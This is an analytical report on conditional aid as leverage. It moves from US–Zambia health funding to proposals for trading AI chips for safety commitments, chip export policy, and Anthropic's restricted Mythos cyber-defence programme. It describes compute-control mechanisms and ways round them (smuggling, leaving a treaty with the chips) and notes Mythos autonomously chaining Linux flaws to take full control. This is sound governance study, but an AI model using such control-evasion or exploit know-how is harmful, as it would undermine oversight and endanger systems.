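A State Department official told Gawel in June that no health agreement contains the words "critical minerals" (*Inside the Zambia Health Funding Agreement*, 2026). A clause that names only the compact can still tie medicine to mining, so this isn't the definitive answer Gawel took it to be. Zambia's health minister could also be telling the truth when he says his ministry never saw a health agreement that mentioned minerals.

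The two governments signed on 8 October 2026. Over five years the United States will contribute $1.52 billion and Zambia $975 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact after removing data and specimen-sharing* (2026). Zambia's government said the agreement had no minerals clauses. The minerals talks continued, and on 27 November Africa Intelligence's *Zambia • Foreign minister expected in Washington* (2026) reported that Haimbe was travelling to Washington to advance a pact.

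Zambia held out, but the deal it signed mainly restored the money Washington had first offered. Health GAP notes that Washington originally pledged $1.5 billion, while the leaked draft offered about $1 billion. The group calculated that the draft would have cut American funding by 53% from its 2024 level. If the signed deal covers the same work, it still cuts funding by about 30%.

### Which terms concerned treatment?

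The draft mixed terms that protected patients with others that had little to do with them.

| What Washington sought | Bearing on treatment | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More Zambian spending on health | Related, because treatment must continue as American money declines | Zambia promised $975 million |
| Tracking of medicines and prosecution of thieves | Related, because stolen drugs may never reach the patients | Zambia dismissed all 150 staff of its medicines agency shortly before signing |
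| Health data for ten years | Related where it shows whether programmes work | The governments limited it to monitoring and left out individual patient records |
| Samples of dangerous germs for 25 years | Partly related, because samples can help to stop epidemics | Washington dropped the demand |
| A compact covering mining | Unrelated | Separate talks continue |

Even a related condition can harm treatment if the penalty is badly chosen. In the draft's example, Zambia raises its health spending by $275 million in 2029 instead of the required $300 million. The United States then cuts its own funding by $25 million, leaving the health system $50 million short. For some failures, including missed hiring targets, the draft allows a cut of twice the shortfall. Those targets come to 40,000 new health workers in five years, half as many again as Zambia already had.

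The requirement to share samples is the hardest term to classify. Quick sharing can help scientists recognise an outbreak and design a vaccine, which protects Zambians as well as Americans. But Zambia would have kept sending samples for two decades after the health money ended, with no guarantee of access to any resulting vaccine. Sharing samples may be reasonable in itself, but it is hard to see why an HIV patient's treatment should depend on it.

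### Should aid serve the donor's interests?

Washington's case deserves consideration. Gonzales said that America had spent over $7 billion on Zambian health since 2000, and that much of the health system began to collapse almost immediately when America paused funding in 2025. He thought American money had let Zambian officials neglect their own clinics and pocket public funds. He asked how he could justify such aid to taxpayers unless both countries benefited.

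The administration also argues that business reform would pay for health care. In December 2025 Caleb Orr, a senior State Department official, said the administration wanted to use aid to bring about reforms that would attract investment, create jobs in Zambia and improve American access to supply chains (allAfrica's *President Hichilema and Visiting Senior U.S. Official Agree to a New Way*). The draft would have required monthly briefings on trade and investment for the American embassy, on the grounds that growth would raise revenue for social services.

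The argument about dependence supports a planned handover in which Zambia pays more each year, but not a clause that could stop all the money at once, since a government can't quickly build a supply chain for HIV drugs. The argument about growth is an even weaker defence of the mining demand. Taxes on copper could pay for nurses, but so could taxes on anything else, and by that reasoning a donor could make medicine conditional on almost any economic policy. If the United States wants access to copper, it can offer investment, trade or debt relief in return.

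### What happened when Zimbabwe refused?

Zimbabwe's health talks with Washington collapsed in February 2026. A government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said that the proposal required broad access to health data and virus samples, and raised concerns about fairness and sovereignty (Mutsaka 2026, *A Data-sharing Clause Derailed US-Zimbabwe Health Talks*). The allAfrica report *U.S. Announces End to All Health Funding in Zimbabwe* cites documents to deny that the United States asked for data or minerals in exchange. The denial about data is hard to believe because at least nine African countries have signed agreements to share data and samples with the United States. There is less evidence that it asked for minerals.

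The United States stopped funding Zimbabwe's health programmes at the end of September, after Zimbabwe's government rejected a memorandum of understanding. The US ambassador, Pamela Tremont, said that she respected the decision and promised a responsible handover. She said relations would now turn towards trade and investment, and listed mining among the opportunities (ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026)).

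Zimbabwe had a lot to lose, because treatment was suppressing the virus in roughly 91 of every 100 people with HIV. About 97% of people with HIV knew they had it, 98% of those were on treatment, and the treatment was suppressing the virus in 96% of them. An AIDS tax has raised some money since 2000, but health advocates doubt that the government can absorb the cost. The director of Health GAP predicted a catastrophe. It is too early to measure the effect on patients.

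Namibia also rejected an agreement over data and samples, according to local media. The United States then announced that it would phase out its HIV funding there, though it will still give $45 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Neither government attributed the phase-out to the data dispute. By late September, 35 countries had signed agreements, most of them in Africa.

By ending treatment funding in Zimbabwe after a dispute over data and samples, the United States showed other governments that it would carry out its threat. But in the same week that Tremont announced the cut-off, Haimbe told Adegoke (2026) that Washington had agreed to drop the contested data terms for neighboring Zambia (*Zambia is close to resolving $1.5B US health data dispute*). The United States had therefore agreed to fund treatment there without the terms that Zambia had found unacceptable.

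## Can computing power be offered in return for safety commitments?

A threat to withhold AI chips is easier to believe than a threat to stop supplying HIV drugs, because withholding chips doesn't stop anyone's medical treatment. The most advanced chips are also scarce, so the seller will soon find another buyer for a shipment one country loses. Several researchers propose using this leverage for safety. The countries that control compute would supply it only to those that accept limits on dangerous AI.

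### Why does compute suit a bargain?

A regulator can count chips, follow them from the factory and stop a shipment at the border. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The other ingredients of AI are harder to control, since people can carry research ideas across borders in their heads. Regulators usually measure a model's training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

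Very few firms can make AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), lists the main steps in making them. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips use.

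Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply of AI chips with the nuclear trade. Each of the nuclear goods that exporters control for their possible military use has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of advanced chips. Controls on advanced AI chips would not affect most electronics, because only about one chip in 400,000 is of this kind.

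Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. A supplier can therefore punish a broken promise by stopping the next delivery, without seizing anything. This leverage depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if it didn't.

### Who would give what, and on what condition?

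*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a scheme based on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which set out to promote civil nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member countries would regulate frontier models on their territory to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with AI's help. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits with the rest, and all members would keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members. A poorer member could choose among cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, training for its engineers, and cash.

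Experts from a new international body would inspect members, and members would review one another. Powerful states would also use their intelligence agencies to look for violations. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier chips and software. But O'Keefe points out that a country could join, collect its chips and leave with them. He wants benefits that are robust to this kind of betrayal, but doesn't say how to design them.

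Belfield proposes four institutions, each using access to chips as an incentive. The first is domestic regulation, under which a government would let a company gather enough chips for a frontier training run only if it gave notice of the run, protected the model from theft and shared its safety tests. The second is an International AI Agency, which would set common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The fourth is a training centre that the United States, its allies and private companies would pay for together.

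To check compliance, Belfield would start with a unique identity for each chip and a registry of owners, then add random audits. Later chips could have checks built in. An inspector could send a chip a coded question and time the answer, since a chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer to reply. A chip could also require a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. That would solve O'Keefe's problem, because a country that left with its chips would soon find them useless. However, engineers still have to develop these features without making the chips slower, costlier or less secure.

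Scholefield and colleagues review the rewards that researchers have suggested for countries that sign a safety treaty. These include a joint laboratory, a share of AI's benefits and better terms of trade. Under the trade proposal, by Trager and others, an international organisation would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The review cites evidence that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

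Even so, the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend doesn't trade chips for safety. Public institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and governments would pause any that the institutes judged too risky. Inspectors would track chip sales and data centres, but only to find large training runs. Negotiators would still have to agree on the threshold, and existing proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Until they did, a country couldn't tell whether it would be giving up anything it wanted.

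*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the MIRI team, proposes the strictest bargain. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervised those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Members could keep using existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

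At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so their owners could do little harm without being noticed. But better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

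Members could use the coalition's supervised computers for socially useful work, and poorer members would get technical help. Non-members would get no AI chips from the coalition and could face sanctions and bans on their AI services. If a non-member moved towards superintelligence, members could sabotage the project. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

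For a country that could previously buy chips freely, this is closer to a threat than an offer, because the coalition would first take away its access and then return part of it in exchange for joining. Only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, so other countries would have little say in the rules. Scher and colleagues could reply that nobody has a right to build something that might kill everyone. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

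That reply justifies controls on large training runs much better than it justifies a general denial of chips. The difference follows from the earlier test for when a condition is worthwhile. Compute used to train a dangerous model does more harm than good without safeguards, but compute used to read X-rays is just as useful whether or not the government has signed.

### What if the recipient wants independence?

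*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists growth, independence and geopolitical gain as motives for sharing. People with different motives can agree on a shipment of chips but disagree completely about the conditions. Suppose a government wants compute so that its universities can build medical software in local languages. A donor interested in growth may be content to rent it time on an American cloud service, while a donor looking for partners in AI safety will want to add safety rules. But if the government wanted to depend less on foreigners, a computer that foreigners can switch off doesn't help much.

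The Centre's researchers give two examples of conditions that could defeat the goal of independence: a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the provider's cloud. They also worry that devices that let outsiders monitor shared chips could limit what a country does with them. The renewable certificate that Belfield describes would make a safety bargain far easier to enforce, but it has the same drawback in an extreme form, because the recipient would need a foreign government's continuing permission to run its own computers.

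Conditions can also be used to coerce. A powerful state might restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then present lifting the restrictions as a benefit. Or it might supply AI on generous terms, wait until another country's hospitals and tax offices relied on it, and then threaten to cut them off. Recipients also have reason to doubt that promised benefits will arrive. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid.

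Sharing computing power without conditions also has dangers. It could give powerful AI models to people who would misuse them, and having more developers near the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. In some models of competition between states, helping a country that has fallen behind could bring it close enough to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. The Centre's researchers think these harms could outweigh the benefits.

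One proposal is that cloud companies could check what kind of work customers run, to prevent anyone from using shared compute to train a high-risk model. Cloud access is easier to supervise and withdraw than a shipment of chips, so it suits a donor worried about misuse. It does not suit a country worried about how the donor might use that control.

### What did the nuclear bargain achieve?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, is the main precedent for trading technology for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they can obtain reactors, fuel and expertise for peaceful purposes, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Belfield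 bases the Secure Chips Agreement on Article III, which restricts nuclear exports when the receiving country doesn't accept the safeguards.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low. It didn't stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, from getting nuclear weapons, or North Korea, which joined, left and then built a bomb. Many countries without nuclear weapons resent the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has lasted more than half a century. Countries that can't train frontier models might come to resent a chip treaty for the same reason.

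A more serious worry is that the reward itself helped countries to build weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

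Other scholars disputed the finding, including Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's research had traced the danger to sensitive help, such as uranium enrichment plants, rather than to civil cooperation in general. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because a government that secretly wanted a bomb had a good reason to ask for a reactor.

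Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that the political effects of nuclear power offset the technical ones. Nuclear power makes a country more able to build a bomb, but it also attracts attention that can expose a secret weapons project. And it makes sanctions more damaging, because the country may need foreign fuel and equipment to generate electricity. Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, since Fuhrmann studied many kinds of civil assistance and Miller studied nuclear power programmes. A research reactor could teach a country useful skills without giving it much to lose, while a large power industry would give it both the skills and a lot to lose.

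If Miller is right, a country that depends on imported chips would have more to lose by cheating on a safety agreement. But a country seeking technological independence wants to escape that dependence.

The nuclear evidence also suggests separating the useful part of a technology from the dangerous part. The United States' 2009 nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates required the country to give up making its own nuclear fuel, because the same process can produce bomb material. According to a page introducing Cleary in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the Obama administration later sought the same promise from Taiwan. In AI, a provider could supply compute for running existing models but not for training new ones.

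That line is harder to enforce with chips. A power station can't enrich uranium, but the same chips can often both run and train models. O'Keefe also notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a broad ban on exporting them would sacrifice more.

Suppliers may not enforce the condition. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that states gave civil nuclear help mainly to strengthen their allies, their enemies' enemies and fellow democracies, and found very little evidence that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons explained who received it. A government that supplies chips to win an ally would likewise have a reason to overlook a bad inspection report.

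### What has the United States asked for its chips?

The American government has used chips mainly to protect its technological lead and win partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained shut out. A large middle group faced limits, but a government in that group could double its allowance by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with Washington's. Clean-energy policy, unlike the other two conditions, has no obvious connection to keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

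In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel reports complaints that the rule was unenforceable and kept American companies out of important markets. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. A government that had begun changing its laws to earn more chips would have found that the reward no longer existed.

The Trump administration replaced this system with separate deals. In May 2025 it agreed to support a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to prevent the diversion of chips and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each to one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.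 The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended further partnerships in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the American lead in compute.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. An executive order that month set up the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. A ministry with few engineers may welcome a complete package, but a country that wants to build its own models could end up with the dependence it was trying to avoid.

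The American government has also made payment a condition of access. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The payment does not reduce the safety risks of China having the chips.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chains. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and in March 2026 it had no licensing requirements. The European Union signed the group's declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). By then the group had 24 members, and an American official announced a scheme to speed their AI goods through Panama (The National (2026)).

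Membership in Pax Silica seems to depend more on what a country can contribute than on how it governs AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the group as more transactional than Biden-era policy and says at least three members have made funding commitments. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) praises it as a diplomatic achievement because Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other.

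The table sorts the main conditions by whether the safe use of chips requires them.

| Condition | Where it appears | Does safe use require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure data centres and reports on their use | Gulf chip approvals | Yes, because thieves or front companies could misuse the chips |
| Checks on where chips are | Belfield's proposal and the AI Action Plan | Yes, because smuggled chips escape every other rule |
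| Limits on large training runs | The treaty from Scher and colleagues | Yes, if such runs are dangerous, but they also block independent development |
| A limit that keeps the recipient behind the United States | CNAS's advice | Disputed |
| Investment in American data centres | Agreement with the Emirates | No |
| A share of sales revenue | Chip sales to China | No |
| Diplomatic alignment | Pax Silica | Mostly no, though allies can help to stop smuggling |

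The limit that protects America's lead is hard to classify. Its defenders can argue that a country comfortably ahead of its rivals has more time to test its models. That would make the limit a related condition, but only if the leader used the time for testing. Without that requirement, almost anything that helped American companies would count as a safety measure.

The United States has shown that it can attach conditions to chips, but no published American term appears to require a foreign buyer to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. That requirement is close to the centre of O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, so the United States hasn't yet tried the exchange of chips for safety that they propose.

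### Could the partner go elsewhere?

A country that dislikes American terms can turn to China, where Huawei and other companies make AI chips. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chinese offers of technology might come with fewer rules. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Emirates increasingly work with China on AI. It adds that American products will have to compete with systems that countries such as India develop themselves. But China has struggled to reproduce the most advanced steps in chip-making, so a country that wants a very large training cluster will still find American chips hard to replace.

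Smuggling is another way around the controls. Belfield judged it relatively small in 2024, but American prosecutors have since charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips.

Open models probably do more to weaken the bargain. As of late 2026, the best of them are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American models. A health ministry can download one, adapt it and run it on a modest number of older or Chinese chips. It doesn't need a frontier training run, so a threat to withhold a large cluster gives it little reason to cooperate. This alternative could become less attractive if China restricts foreign access to its best models, which its officials have discussed.

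Countries that only want to use AI therefore have the most alternatives, and there is the least reason to impose safety conditions on them. A country that wants to train frontier models has fewer suppliers to choose from, and its training runs are the ones that most need oversight. This favours a narrow bargain that covers only large clusters. However, only rich countries could afford such clusters, and they can offer investment instead of safety commitments. The Emirates' agreement shows that Washington is willing to accept investment.

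China is the hardest country to persuade. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls and similar measures weaken countries' ability and willingness to cooperate on AI safety. Its contributors include Chinese technology companies that would benefit from looser controls, so the report is weak evidence about what China would do if it could buy more chips. Belfield points out that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to earn access, which a flat ban does not. But that access will be worth less to China as its own chips improve.

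## Should AI tools and safety knowledge that protect everyone be withheld as leverage?

A country that refuses to share a safety measure may make itself less safe, whereas refusing to sell chips loses it a sale. Suppose American and Chinese hospitals run the same free software, and an American agency finds a flaw in it. If the agency withholds the fix until Beijing makes a concession, the unfixed Chinese computers endanger American ones, much as pirated copies of Windows endangered paying customers. The agency also can't easily fix the American copies in the meantime, because anyone could find the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

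The earlier test for when a condition is worthwhile changes if the provider also benefits from the rival's repair. In a hypothetical example, the repair is worth 30 to the provider, the risk that the rival misuses what it learns subtracts 10, and the concession is worth 20. Sharing freely yields 20. Sharing only in return for the concession yields 40 if the rival agrees and nothing if it refuses, so the condition is worthwhile only if the chance of agreement is better than even. The commitment problem also arises, because the rival knows that withholding would hurt the provider.

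If the harm from misuse were 40 instead, sharing freely would do 10 more harm than good. The provider would then have a good reason to withhold the tool, unrelated to leverage. It could also look for a condition that makes misuse less likely. If a promise to keep the tool on guarded computers cut the harm from misuse back to 10, sharing on that condition would again be worth 20.

### What did the United States tell other countries about nuclear locks?

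In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that destroyed American cities.

Washington then shared the basic designs on its own initiative, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article "Keep your enemies safer" (2024), cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In December 1962, for example, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

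That had changed by the early 1990s, when China asked for help with similar locks. Engineers now built them deep into the warhead, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American designs. Better locks can also make an arsenal more useful, because a government that trusts them may be willing to spread its weapons among more units and keep them ready to fire.

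The two countries found it easier to cooperate on civil nuclear matters. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was a latecomer to nuclear power, safety and security and was eager to learn from the United States, the leader in all three. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, until American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the exchange. The two governments later opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

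After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material and other help to protect Pakistan's arsenal. The administration also considered sharing the locks but decided that the law didn't allow it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping any other country make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore stood in the way of help to Pakistan but not to China, which is one of the five.

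Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. A country that receives AI chips with a remote off switch has the same worry. The Soviet case suggests that a country can avoid this worry by learning how a lock works and building its own.

American officials cited secrecy and law as their reasons for withholding the locks, and they don't appear to have been seeking votes or trade concessions. This history therefore offers little support for using safety measures as leverage, though it does support some caution about what to share.

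### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

Much AI safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and more pleasant to work with, so a developer that taught a rival the method would also improve the rival's product.

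Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in the electricity grid. It could also give the rival a chance to sabotage something both sides use. They then assess four areas of research for these dangers.

| Area | What rivals might work on together | What could go wrong |
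|---|---|---|
| Verification | Methods of checking how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware, or one side hides a weakness in the method so that it can cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one | Governments push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or a shared cluster of chips | The rival uses the same resources to build stronger models |
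| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers | The rival learns how to get better performance from its own models |

They think verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. A method of measuring how much compute someone used probably won't improve anyone's model, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. They suggest preventing sabotage by developing the checking methods in public and paying outsiders who find weaknesses.

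Evaluations are riskier to share because testers look for ways to get the most out of a model, and those methods can also improve a rival's models. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons are even more sensitive, because writing them requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

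RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the nuclear locks. It suggests that the United States avoid technical work with China and focus on areas such as incident reporting and risk management procedures. It also notes that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now.

This advice protects secrets, but it may leave out what would protect people most. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately don't compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Suppose a Chinese developer can't stop its model from explaining how to make a virus more infectious. A shared reporting standard would help other countries learn of the problem once somebody noticed it. A training method that made the model refuse would prevent the harm, including to Americans, but it might also improve the model in other ways. Refusing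 to share the method is reasonable if that improvement is large, but much less so if the developer could get the same improvement from published research, as will often be the case when its models are only months behind.

American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI safety without waiting for their governments. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed in November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither required them to share a technical method.

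### Who was allowed to use Mythos?

Anthropic, a private company, faced a similar choice in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

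Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for defence, which meant finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

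The case for the restriction is strong. A model that can find flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers, and Mythos could write the attacks too. Without human guidance, it combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

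Attackers can also act faster than defenders. They can exploit a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. In May Anthropic admitted that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. If it had released Mythos to everyone at once, a hospital with one overworked technician would have had the same tool as the criminals attacking it, and would probably have lost. Giving defenders a few months' head start could prevent a great deal of harm.

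By the earlier test, a condition limiting Mythos to defence is closely related to its purpose, because the model without restrictions could do more harm than good. But the restriction protects people only if those who get the model make repairs before other companies have similar ones. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many would have them within six to twelve months.

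### Why did Europe's agencies have to wait?

Some of the choices about whom to admit are harder to defend. In April *Politico* contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. But the Germans couldn't test it either, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British institute, by contrast, had tested the model and acted on what it found.

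The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the European Union's AI Office had struggled to hire because of rigid pay scales and slow recruitment. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, so it wasn't refusing to deal with Europe in general. It also hadn't put the model on the European market, so EU law didn't clearly require it to share.

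That may explain why the British got in first, but it doesn't show that leaving the others out helped defence. Every extra user is another place from which someone could steal access, which justifies requiring secure computers but not keeping out an agency that has them. An agency that knows nothing about the model can't tell its country's power companies how urgently to prepare. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told *Politico* he was deeply concerned that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

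Some Europeans looked for other suppliers. In May, Semafor reported that the French company Mistral was discussing a security model with European banks and that OpenAI had offered the EU access to its latest model. A second supplier helps anyone who wants European banks to be secure, but it would weaken the position of a provider that hoped to use access as leverage.

Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The newcomers reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

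Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them would hurt fits the purpose of defence well, and so does making them meet security requirements before they get access. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new partners. Secrecy may protect them from attack, though it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic applied its own standard.

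### Could the partners warn anyone else?

At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they were about to reveal their own weaknesses and feared attackers would target them.

Keeping a software flaw confidential helps defenders for a while. Software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users can update before attackers learn where to look. But a rule that stops a bank from warning a smaller bank with the same software protects the first bank by leaving the smaller one exposed. Lawmakers and others objected that restricting the findings could disadvantage smaller organisations, according to Quartz (2026).

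In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. This was a clear improvement, because one organisation's access could now protect many others. However, each partner still decides whether to share, so a company that finds a flaw in widely used software doesn't have to warn its competitors.

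### Did Japan's banks get access through diplomacy?

Semafor linked access to Mythos with American foreign policy, noting that three Japanese banks had reportedly received it after the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. If Washington had traded a defensive tool for a favour, the case for restriction wouldn't justify that use of leverage.

Bessent's most important meetings about access in Tokyo on 12 May seem to have been with other people. Officials of MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho met him that day, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving the banks access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Japan's government had asked for this too. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, later said Bessent had told her that Japan's government and companies would get access within two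 weeks (Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*). On 22 May, Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* still described the access as yet to come.

Bessent's talks with Takaichi ranged more widely. Adnkronos' *PM Takaichi, U.S. Treasury Chief Meet before Trump’s China Trip* (2026) says the subjects included supply chains, exchange rates and the danger that criminals might misuse models such as Mythos. None of these reports mentions anything that Japan gave in return for access. The banks might also have got access without Bessent. Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, report that Anthropic already planned to include European and British banks. Anthropic didn't respond to their request for comment.

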